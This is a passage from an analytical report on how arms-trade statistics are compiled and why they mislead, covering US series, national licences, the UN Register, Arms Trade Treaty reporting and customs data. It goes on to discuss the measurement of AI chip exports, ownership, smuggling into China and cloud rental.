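Perlo Freeman calls WMEAT's figure for US exports a massive overestimate. Many licences cover equipment and maintenance for American forces stationed abroad, which makes Japan, South Korea and Iraq look like enormous customers. WMEAT spread deliveries over four years, but permission to supply services can last ten, and companies often supply less than they are permitted to. The State Department's wording also suggests that it may count a long agreement again in every year it is in force. Perlo Freeman also calls the CRS figure a severe underestimate, because it omits a large part of the American trade.

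Better delivery figures would settle the matter, but nobody collects them for services sold commercially, which companies need not report and which do not pass through customs. The figures for goods also have problems. Reported commercial deliveries were below $1 billion in some years of the late 1990s and above $30 billion in 2005, 2006 and 2008. In those three years the State Department had apparently searched the whole customs database, which includes shipments to American forces. As a result, total US arms exports in Bromley and Trittenbach's table fall from $50.4 billion in 2008 to $24.0 billion in 2009, which a reader could easily mistake for a collapse in the trade.

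The gap between authorisations and reported deliveries is even wider now than in 1996. The State Department publishes both by country, most recently for fiscal 2024 in *Direct Commercial Sales Authorizations to Foreign Countries and International Organizations* (2026). It does not give a world total, so the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) added up the country figures. CAAT's *US arms exports* (2026) puts reported deliveries at $2.5 billion, about 1 per cent of the more than $200 billion authorised.

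The figures for individual countries explain some of this. The State Department authorised commercial exports of $2.83 billion to Canada and reported shipments of $69 million, or 2 per cent. But $2.34 billion of the authorisations were agreements, which are mainly for services and so hardly appear in shipments. Excluding agreements raises the ratio to 14 per cent for Canada, and from 6 to 19 per cent for the United Kingdom. For Timor-Leste, which bought firearms and ammunition, the authorised and shipped values are identical. No single percentage of authorisations, whether 50 or 100, could therefore be a good estimate of deliveries for each country.

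The shipment figures are doubtful too. The Center for International Policy (2024), an American think tank, suspects that they depend on voluntary reporting by companies. Some of the authorised values are plainly not prices, since the State Department's list has items for Bolivia and Argentina at $1 each.

Officials still use authorisations in headline totals. Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* gives State Department totals for defence sales of $318.7 billion in fiscal 2024 and $331.2 billion in fiscal 2025. The 2024 total combines $117.9 billion in Foreign Military Sales with $200.8 billion in commercial authorisations. It would be about $120 billion if it counted reported commercial deliveries instead of authorisations. All of the growth in 2025 came from authorisations, which rose 13 per cent while Foreign Military Sales fell 11 per cent.

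### National reports and open licences

Many other exporting countries publish annual reports. European Union (EU) members must report the licences they grant, and the EU combines their figures in a joint report that also covers deliveries for most members. Licence figures show how a government applies its export rules, including which customers it accepts or refuses, but they are much less useful for measuring trade.

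The ratio of the value of licences to the value of deliveries differs greatly between countries. Perlo Freeman found that over the long term, licences were worth about as much as deliveries in Sweden and about ten times as much as deliveries in Hungary, but he could not find out why.

A change in licensing procedure can also greatly change the figures. French companies used to need one licence to negotiate, another to sign a contract and a third to deliver. From 2015, France granted a single licence at the negotiating stage, when most deals still fall through. According to Perlo Freeman, the value of its licences grew to about €150 billion a year. Bromley and Trittenbach list French licences for 2016 at only $15.4 billion, so figures with the same label may measure different things.

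Open licences cause the opposite error. A single licence permits one shipment of a stated quantity and value. An open licence lets a company ship a type of equipment repeatedly, in any quantity, for as long as the licence lasts, so the government has no value to report. In the second quarter of 2017, the United Kingdom granted 33 single licences for exports to Saudi Arabia, worth £836 million. The 11 open licences from the same quarter added nothing to that sum. If a company moves its business from single licences to open ones, the official value of licences will fall even if the company exports more.

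The United Kingdom publishes the value of its arms export orders but not of its deliveries. Orders were worth more than licences in nine of the ten years from 2007 to 2016, and more than ten times as much in 2007 ($22.4 billion against $2.1 billion). Orders include some aerospace products and services outside the usual definition of arms, and the two figures may not cover the same deals. Even so, such a large and persistent gap suggests that much of the British trade takes place under open licences.

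To estimate a world total, SIPRI has to fill in missing delivery figures. Where a government publishes only orders, SIPRI counts their full value a year later. Where it publishes only licences, SIPRI counts half their value. WMEAT's compilers chose the same fraction in 1997, but SIPRI based it on data from countries that publish both licences and deliveries. Halving is reasonable for a total over many countries but would be badly wrong for a single country with ratios like Hungary's.

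### Germany and Italy

Holtom and colleagues compared the available figures for one country in one year, Germany in 2011.

| Compiler | What it counted | Value in 2011 | Germany's world rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | Major weapons delivered | 1.2 billion TIV | 5th |
| CRS | Arms and related services delivered | $1.6 billion | 6th |
| CRS | Arms and related services ordered | $100 million | 7th |
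| German government | "War weapons" delivered | €1.3 billion ($1.65 billion) | none available |
| German government | Individual licences for all military equipment | €5.4 billion ($6.9 billion) | none available |

Holtom and colleagues could not use the German government's data to rank Germany among exporters for 2011, because several other exporters had not yet published their figures. For 2010, Germany ranked fourth by deliveries and fifth by licences.

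The German legal category of "war weapons" excludes much military equipment and made up 31 per cent of the value of individual licences in 2011. German companies must report deliveries of war weapons but not of other military equipment, so no official figure exists for all of Germany's deliveries. The government also granted collective licences, which cover joint projects with other countries, worth another €5.38 billion. A journalist could therefore cite official sources for German arms exports of either €1.3 billion or nearly €11 billion.

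SIPRI counts half the value of all German licences, including collective ones, in its world total because the figure for war weapons alone is too narrow. For 2011 this rule would give Germany about $8 billion in 2016 prices, compared with $1.9 billion for war weapons.

The CRS figure is suspicious because it is almost the same as the official German figure for war weapons, though it is supposed to cover far more. Perlo Freeman noticed a similar match for 2015. CRS may have used the German figure without allowing for its narrow definition, but this can't be checked because the sources are unpublished.

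The figures for Italy are further evidence that CRS undercounted European exports. CRS put Italian deliveries in 2015 at $1.8 billion, while the EU's annual report gave $3.6 billion. Perlo Freeman trusts the EU figure more, because it covers deliveries under licence and uses a detailed list of equipment that all members share. CRS seems to have undercounted orders too. It valued Germany's orders from developing countries in 2006 at $1.9 billion, citing submarine deals with Brazil and Israel. Holtom and colleagues found public reports that put those two deals alone at about $2.6 billion. They say CRS may also have underestimated British and Chinese exports, in which case Germany's rank could be about right even though its total was too low.

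Licences and deliveries can show opposite trends. According to Bromley and Trittenbach, the value of Italy's licences rose from $8.9 billion in 2015 to $16.2 billion in 2016, while the value of its deliveries fell from $3.6 billion to $3.2 billion.

### The end of the American series

The State Department no longer publishes WMEAT. Congress repealed the legal requirement for it in December 2021, and the department posted the last edition, which covers 2009–2019, the same month. The department announced the end of the series in August 2022, in *Department of State Announces Publication of 38th and Final Edition* (2022).

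The CRS series also seems to have ended, without any announcement. *Congressional Research Service Reports on Conventional Weapons Systems*, a list the Federation of American Scientists last updated in September 2024, includes no edition after December 2016. The series had already lapsed once, between August 2012 and December 2015. CRS still publishes short briefs on American arms sales, but these do not replace its tables of the world's suppliers.

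Opinions differ on how much the loss of WMEAT matters. Cohen and Allen, in *Ukraine arms transfers still tracked after US State Dept. kills report*, describe it as an overview of data available elsewhere. Responsible Statecraft's *Where are our weapons going?* reports that experts thought it overcounted sales, but treats its end as part of a wider loss of information about American exports. WMEAT assumed that every licence ended in a delivery, so it was of little help in estimating a world total.

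The underlying American data have become less detailed too. The Pentagon's annual book on Foreign Military Sales now gives only one yearly sum for each recipient, according to the Stimson Center's *Bad and Getting Worse*. The State Department's reports on commercial sales have also lost detail. The report for 2008 showed that the United States had authorised 325 non-automatic firearms for Colombia, worth $1,869,129. The 2021 edition gives only a single figure for Colombia of about 3,247 items, which combines guns with gun-related equipment.

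## What states report about themselves: the UN Register, the Arms Trade Treaty and customs data

With both American series gone, the main official figures for the world's arms trade come from governments' own reports and depend on what governments are willing to disclose. The UN runs a voluntary register, the Arms Trade Treaty obliges its members to report, and customs services record some weapons along with other goods.

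### How the UN Register works

The UN set up its Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and received the first reports in 1993. Each year it asks member states how many weapons they exported and imported the year before in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. The UN chose these categories because it considered the weapons indispensable for an attack (Wezeman 2019, *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*). States can also report their small arms transfers, the weapons they already hold and those they buy from their own factories.

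The Register counts items, so a frigate and a missile each count as one. If a state reports only "10 battle tanks", a reader can't tell whether they are new or fifty years old. A UN expert group recommended in 2025 that states name the model, according to *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026).

A state that neither exported nor imported any of these weapons can submit a "nil" return. Without one, nobody can tell whether the state had nothing to report or just didn't report. In 2016 another expert group recommended letting states submit nil returns for three years in advance to save them work, although a state that does so can only predict that it will have nothing to report.

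The entries vary in accuracy and coverage. In a 2015 review, SIPRI found that the United Kingdom had reported eight Typhoon fighters for Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer reported delivering 11. The British government had used a yearly average based on licences that lasted several years. Only two of the UK's 35 export entries concerned military users, and most of the others were ships for scrap or old aircraft and vehicles for museums and collectors. The United States reported 20 F-16 fighters for Egypt in 2013, although it had delivered only eight before suspending most military aid. India left out the tanks and aircraft that it assembled from Russian kits or built under licence, which SIPRI's database counts as imports.

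### Reporting as a legal duty

The Arms Trade Treaty came into force in December 2014 and had 118 members by August 2026, though neither the United States nor Russia was among them. Members must report each year's arms exports and imports by 31 May of the following year. The treaty covers the Register's seven categories and also requires reports on small arms. More states reported on small arms as a result. Costa and Holtom found that 58 treaty members did so in the first year, compared with 23 states through the Register.

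The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to report arms transfers, but gives them discretion over what they disclose and to whom. A state may report authorisations instead of deliveries, and values instead of quantities. It may leave out anything it considers commercially sensitive or important to national security, and it may restrict the report to other treaty members.

Most members of the Arms Trade Treaty miss the deadline for their annual reports. *Status of Reporting*, a presentation by the treaty's secretariat, shows that only 41 per cent of the members that owed a report for 2025 submitted it on time, and 61 per cent had submitted it by late August 2026 (Nijs, 2026). Members kept 30 per cent of the submitted reports from the public, up from 8 per cent of the reports for 2015.

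*Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), a Stimson Center review, examined the 50 public reports for 2024 then available. Twenty-two states reported exports of major weapons. Twelve counted deliveries, four counted authorisations, three used a mixture and three did not specify. The United Kingdom stated that its figures included both kinds but did not say which were which. Adding up the 22 reports would therefore mix deliveries with authorisations, and the total would not measure either.

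At least five states withheld details of what they had sent to Ukraine. Poland left out its donations to Ukraine altogether, although they are the main reason for the surge in Polish exports that SIPRI recorded.

The 2026 review came from the ATT Monitor, a project that grades the reports. A "meaningfully transparent" report has to be public, break the transfers down by type of weapon, name the trading partners, distinguish authorisations from deliveries, and give numbers or values. Only 26 members met this standard for 2024, the Monitor's researcher Alexandra Marksteiner said in the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a transcript of the press event. They made up 23 per cent of the members that owed a report, the lowest share so far and down from almost half for 2015.

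Even so, more members than in 2023 broke down their transfers by type and separated authorisations from deliveries, according to Control Arms' *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), a statement on the Monitor's findings. A report with these details still fails the test if its government keeps it private. The Monitor updates its scores when late reports arrive, so the 2024 figure may rise, though it is unlikely to reach half.

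### Participation and coverage

SIPRI counted 126 Register reports for 2001, the highest number for any year. (Wezeman counts 124 because he leaves out the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not UN members.) The number had fallen to 72 for 2009, according to Bromley and Holtom. In early 2017, Bromley and Wezeman counted 44 for 2015, the lowest number since the Register began, in *Transparency in arms transfers*, a section of SIPRI's yearbook. The number has since recovered.

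| Year of the transfers | Register reports | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 126 | 2015 |
| 2009 | 72 | early 2011 |
| 2015 | 44 | early 2017 |
| 2017 | 48 | early 2019 |
| 2024 | 76 | August 2026 |
| 2025 | 72 | August 2026 |

Some of the decline removed little information about actual weapons, because nil returns fell especially sharply, from over half of all reports for 2007 to less than a quarter for 2014. The recovery is also partly due to a change in paperwork. Since the reports for 2021, treaty members have been able to tick a box that lets the secretariat forward their report to the UN for use in the Register, and they did so with 41 of the 70 treaty reports for 2025. A state's Register and treaty reports are therefore often copies of the same statement, so agreement between them is no evidence that it is correct.

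The number of reports is a poor guide to how much of the trade they cover. Only 48 of 193 UN members reported for 2017, yet the UN's disarmament office estimated that the Register captured over 90 per cent of the global arms trade. Wezeman found this plausible because nine of the ten largest exporters had reported, though only three of the ten largest importers had.

Stohl and Bramlett found that 68 states had reported to the Register for 2024 by October 2025, 20 more than Wezeman counted for 2017, but these reports probably covered much less of the trade. Their lists of reporting states do not include the United States, France or Russia, which by SIPRI's figures supply more than half of the world's major arms. Importers' reports fill part of such a gap, and some of the three may have been among the eight states that reported later.

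### Two reports of the same shipment

Because both parties to a transfer can report it, researchers can check one report against the other. The second party's version of the same flow is called mirror data. Suppose that an exporter reports sending 20 armoured vehicles, worth $40 million, and the importer reports receiving 15, worth $33 million. Both could be telling the truth:

| | Vehicles | Value ($ million) |
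|---|---|---|
| Exporter's report | 20 | 40 |
| Vehicles that left in December and arrived in January | −3 | −6 |
| Armoured ambulances that the importer classes as ordinary vehicles | −2 | −4 |
| Freight and insurance, which only the importer includes | 0 | +3 |
| Importer's report | 15 | 33 |

The differences here come from timing, classification and valuation. If a third country re-exports the vehicles, the original exporter may name that country as the buyer while the final recipient names the original exporter. Fraud can also cause differences, as when a trader understates a value to pay less duty. Governments also disagree about what counts as a transfer. The United States does not report weapons that it leases or lends, because it still owns them, but the countries that receive them often do. Sometimes one side does not report a transfer at all.

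Missing entries are the most common problem in the Register. Wezeman compared exporters' and importers' entries for 2017, excluding 78 export entries that did not belong there, such as items for civilian use. Importers had reported no counterpart for 141 of the remaining 222 export entries. Another 61 had a counterpart that did not match, and only 20 matched, even though he accepted differences of up to 25 per cent.

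He also found that exporters had named 86 states as recipients. Only 33 of these submitted a report, and 15 of the 33 filed a nil return for imports. Some of those 15 may have received only museum pieces or other items outside the Register's scope, but a nil return does not prove that a country imported nothing.

When two governments' reports disagree, the mismatch alone does not show which is wrong. Agreement between them is only moderately reassuring, because two errors can cancel out and both governments may have the same reason to leave something out.

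### Customs records

Customs services classify goods under an international system of numerical codes, and many countries send the resulting figures to a UN database called Comtrade. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, used these data to study the trade in small arms in 2019–24. In that period 156 countries reported more than 77,500 transfers, to or from 230 countries and territories. Each "transfer" is a year's total, in dollars, for one category of weapon traded between two places, so it may combine many shipments.

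Far more countries report customs data than report to the Register, probably because governments collect the data anyway for taxes and trade policy. But customs codes were not designed for arms control and suit some weapons much better than others.

The Small Arms Survey uses one customs code as a stand-in for military-style small arms, although customs officers sometimes enter other equipment under it. The Survey leaves out some light weapons and their ammunition because they share codes with unrelated goods. Larger equipment is even harder to identify. Most military aircraft and electronics have no code of their own, so a military transport plane can fall under the same code as an airliner, and a military radar under the same code as a civilian one. Warships have a code, but a patrol boat or supply ship may be recorded as a civilian vessel. Customs data on AI chips have a similar problem.

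Comtrade covers commercial shipments, so it may miss weapons that one army hands directly to another, including some military aid. A flow appears in the data only if the exporter or the importer reports it. This is why the Survey describes its data as skewed towards more transparent countries, which can look like bigger arms traders than secretive countries with the same trade.

### Late and missing reports

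Participation in the Register looks lower for recent years than it turns out to be, because some states submit their reports years late. An earlier count found 44 reports for 2015, but the 2019 edition of Bromley and Wezeman's *Transparency in arms transfers* gives 55. By then 2016 had replaced 2015 as the year with the fewest reports, with 45 received so far.

Late reports can make a rise in participation look like a fall. By October 2025, treaty members had submitted 69 per cent of the reports due for 2023 and 64 per cent of those due for 2024, but the 2023 reports had an extra year to arrive. When Stohl and Bramlett made the same count a year earlier, only 58 per cent of the 2023 reports had come in, so participation at the same stage had risen by six percentage points. The evidence for the latest fall is stronger because Nijs compares the share submitted by each year's conference of treaty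 members, which went from 64 per cent for 2024 to 61 per cent for 2025.

New members also pull the average down. Members eventually submitted 87 per cent of the treaty reports due for 2015, but only 69 per cent of those due for 2024. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), 83 per cent of the 61 states that owed a report for 2015 had reported for 2024 by March 2026, only slightly below their rate for 2015. This implies that only about half of the 52 states that joined later had done so. Many of the newer members have no established system for controlling arms transfers, and so perhaps no records from which to compile a report.

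These gaps matter most when someone uses the reports to measure the arms trade. If a large exporter stops reporting, the recorded total falls even if it exports as much as before. The total can also rise without any growth in trade if states report more of their transfers. When a journalist at the Monitor's launch asked what the reports showed about global arms sales, Marksteiner replied that states had publicly reported more transfers for 2024 than for the early 2020s. That could mean more trade, more openness or both. Comparing only the states that reported in every year would be safer, but it would leave out the rest.

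Total imports and exports do not match either. In the public treaty reports for 2024, the Monitor counted about 500,000 exported major weapons but only 30,000 imported ones, mainly because many of the largest importers have not joined the treaty. Missiles presumably make up most of the exports, since half a million items cannot be mostly tanks and aircraft. A country that stopped exporting warships could therefore still raise its total by exporting a few thousand more missiles.

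### Why the registers are still useful

The Register's founders wanted to build confidence between states more than to produce statistics. SIPRI's *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* explains that governments can use the reports in talks with their neighbours, to avoid miscalculating or exaggerating a threat. A government that fears its neighbour has bought 200 tanks may be somewhat reassured to learn that the neighbour bought 40. For this purpose, states have to submit credible reports, but the reports need not be comparable with one another.

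Participation has been lowest where such reassurance would be most valuable. For 2017, only one of 54 African states and one of 15 Middle Eastern states reported. At least eight African states reported for 2024. Saudi Arabia, one of the world's largest importers, had never submitted a report when SIPRI reviewed the Register in 2015. Its purchases were still partly visible because the United Kingdom had reported the Typhoons.

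The reports also give legislators a public record to question ministers about, and a minister can dismiss a researcher's estimate more easily than an entry in the ministry's own return. Having two systems helps because a state that restricts one report may publish the other. For 2024, ten states, including Brazil and China, restricted their treaty reports but reported publicly to the Register, where China disclosed its exports of major weapons.

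The reports are most useful to researchers alongside other sources, because each can omit deliveries that the other includes. SIPRI found that the Turkish and Ukrainian returns to the Register for 2014 added deliveries or details that had not been public, while the American return omitted 12 F-16s for Oman and five maritime patrol aircraft for India, although the US government or the manufacturers had announced them elsewhere.

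## Exports of AI chips

Exports of AI chips resemble conventional arms deliveries more closely than anything else in AI does. Unlike a file of model weights, a chip can be in only one place at a time and has to be shipped there. A leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia, a US company, designs most AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei account for most of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the American designs. No government publishes a register of who has bought these chips, so outside researchers compile the figures from open sources, much as SIPRI does for weapons.

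### Four ways to measure a shipment

Dollar figures are the easiest to find, because listed companies have to report their revenue, but the number of chips a dollar buys changes with prices. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the average price of Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 at about $31,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. At those prices, the same sum would have bought about a fifth more chips in 2025 than in 2023.

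Counting chips avoids the problem of prices, but it requires agreement on what one chip is. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors. He had counted both pieces of silicon in each package, so the usual count would be three million. A count also gives old and new chips equal weight, as the UN Register does with tanks.

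Researchers therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents. In its *AI Chip Owners* dataset, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides a chip's speed in 8-bit operations per second by the H100's speed. (8-bit operations use numbers stored as eight binary digits, which are less precise than longer numbers but quicker to process.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

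US export rules use a similar unit, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. Multiplying by the bit length makes fast work on short numbers comparable with slower work on long ones. Exporters must use the bit length that gives the highest result. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs 989.5 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the US formula does not use that figure.

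Neither unit accounts for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. This omission matters for chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 threshold for one of the new controls. The table compares 10,000 of each chip, using Nvidia's specifications and average 2024 prices estimated by You et al.

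| Unit | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 H20s | H100 total divided by H20 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Price | $282 million | $122 million | 2.3 |
| TPP | 158 million | 24 million | 6.7 |
| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,500 | 6.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 33,500 | 40,000 | 0.84 |

The H100s have much higher processing speed, but the H20s have more memory bandwidth. Which matters more depends on the job. Suppose a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes. To produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights from memory. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can't exceed about 48 tokens per second, while an H20 could reach 57. If the operator serves many users at once, the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them, and the H100's faster processor becomes an advantage again. Processing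 speed usually matters most in training too.

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At about $12,000 each, that is roughly 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI counts them as 220,000 H100-equivalents, but their combined memory bandwidth is about that of 1.8 million H100s. Using H100-equivalents alone would therefore underestimate China's capacity to run models for users.

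The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now sets separate ceilings for total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs what Nvidia may sell to China.

### Who owns the chips

At the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of these came from its own TPU chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

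The percentages are shares of the leading chips from five designers. They exclude gaming processors, which some people use for AI, and chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals. Epoch AI assigns chips to countries by the owner's headquarters, so chips in a Google data centre in Finland count as American. Its separate dataset on the location of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI chips. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of where the chips physically are.

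To estimate sales, You and colleagues mostly divide revenue by price. For example, analysts believed that Nvidia earned over $12 billion from the H20 in 2024, which at around $12,000 each is about a million chips. The method is harder to apply when a company doesn't say how much it earned from each product. Google never discloses how many TPUs it buys, so You and colleagues work from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon, they start with two data centres that hold about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips, and assume that this is roughly half of all Trainium2s in use.

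Estimates of chip numbers based on revenue are sensitive to the assumed price. You et al. attribute about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200 up to October 2025. That equals about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, but only 4.2 million at $30,000.

Huang said publicly that Nvidia had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, close to the model's estimate of 4.3 million. This agreement gives the model only limited support, because You and colleagues had raised their price assumptions after an earlier version gave a higher chip count than Nvidia had disclosed. The Blackwell figure is probably a better test. The model gives 2.54 million, about 15 per cent below the 3 million that Huang's statement implies.

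Revisions can also look like growth. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents. By April the total was around 20 million. Some of the increase came from newer sales data, but Epoch AI had also changed its assumptions about Google's purchases, which raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36 per cent. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an error that had inflated the ownership total by about a million H100-equivalents until mid-April. As with the Congressional Research Service's tables, readers should compare years only within one edition.

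### Customs codes and trade routes

Customs officers record actual shipments, but their codes are as poorly suited to tracking AI chips as they are to tracking military radars. A bare processor falls under code 8542.31, together with the processors in phones and washing machines. A circuit board with a processor mounted on it often falls under 8473.30, which covers computer parts in general. A complete AI server can fall under 8471.50, as can a company's payroll server. A sudden rise in value under these codes may well reflect AI hardware, since few other computers cost as much, but the codes don't distinguish an H100 from an H20.

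Trade routes also make chip exports harder to measure. A typical Nvidia chip is designed in California but manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan. It therefore appears in trade statistics as a Taiwanese export and may never pass through the United States, although American export rules still apply to it.

The same chip can also appear several times in export statistics. For example, a Taiwanese factory might send 1,000 chips worth $25 million to an assembler in Malaysia. The assembler builds them into servers worth $34 million and ships these to a warehouse in Singapore, which forwards them to a data centre in Thailand. The three countries' exports add up to $93 million, although the chips were worth $25 million. An analyst can remove some of the double counting where countries report re-exports separately, but not where goods change product code, as these did when the chips became servers.

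Sales figures based on billing addresses overstate deliveries to Singapore, because many companies have their invoices sent there and their goods sent elsewhere. In its accounts for fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent.

Malaysia imports many chips and has large data centres to house them. An import record does not show whether an American cloud company will use the chips, a Chinese company will rent them, or a broker will send them on to China. Mirror data are of limited help in detecting shipments on to China, because a smuggler who declares a server as something else can mislead customs officers at both ends.

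### Smuggling

Huang told the US Senate's banking committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a complicated supply chain and said the chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer". If so, even Nvidia's own sales records would not identify who ended up with the chips.

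Estimates of the volume vary widely. Epoch AI compares its estimate with one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and another by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval for H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
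| Zakaria | to end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and for chips that might not have reached China, and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

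On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each sold. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024. Sales per dealer were much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After Epoch AI added chips for buyers who didn't use a dealer, the median was 700,000 chips. The final estimate was a weighted average of the two distributions.

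The estimated total is particularly sensitive to the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from the reported cases reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of four-fifths, 800,000 at a quarter, and 2 million at a tenth. Epoch AI considers this range of detection rates plausible. Its central value is about a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, though chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

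The three estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on Grunewald and Fist's. Some cases appear on both sides of Epoch AI's own calculation. Epoch AI averaged the two sides, which narrowed its final interval, but this narrowing is fully justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated.

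Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China and implies that most of the rest did too.

The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as an alleged diversion. Huang testified that data centres often leave computers in their boxes for weeks or months. Some of the missing processors could therefore be in unopened boxes, but Huang also said that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling,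 and the Justice Department is still investigating. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a more recent estimate in another unit, putting the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. The figure would equal about 2.1 million H100s if it covers only the chips, or half as many if it covers the whole data centre. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher. Both estimates are well above Epoch AI's median, though SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after the period that Epoch AI covered.

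A technical check could replace some of this guesswork. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Grunewald and Fist made their estimate, suggested that the US government require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Officials would then learn which chips were missing and which exporter sold them.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also use chips that stay in someone else's data centre abroad. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cites reports of Chinese developers doing so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. US rules generally permitted this until November 2026. SIPRI counts all but the shortest leases of weapons as transfers, but Epoch AI's ownership figures count a rented chip as the cloud company's, however long the rental.

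American developers rent on an even larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips on which they train and run their models, so a table of compute by owner would show almost none for two of the world's leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* instead estimates the compute that five developers use, whoever owns it. All five are American, and there is no comparable series for Chinese developers.

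The amount of compute that China rents is therefore a rough guess. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents, the share of the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025 that was available for anyone to rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including rented and smuggled chips. Subtracting Zakaria's figure for smuggled chips and Epoch AI's figure for those that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home leaves somewhat more than a million rented ones. This calculation combines several uncertain estimates, but it suggests that China may get more American compute through the cloud than through smuggling.

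China's share of the world's compute depends on which of these categories one includes. Legal purchases and domestic production alone give just over 5 per cent. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling raises the share to roughly 8 or 9 per cent. ChinaTalk's broadest count gives about 14 per cent, although ChinaTalk itself describes it as about an eighth.

### Home production and old chips

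Export figures also exclude the chips a country makes for itself. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, but analysts disagree about how many Ascend chips it made. The last column below converts the analysts' 2025 figures to H100 equivalents using the speeds in You et al., by which a 910B equals about 0.34 of an H100 and a 910C about 0.78.

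| Estimate for 2025 | 910B chips | 910C chips | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both types together | | at most 160,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
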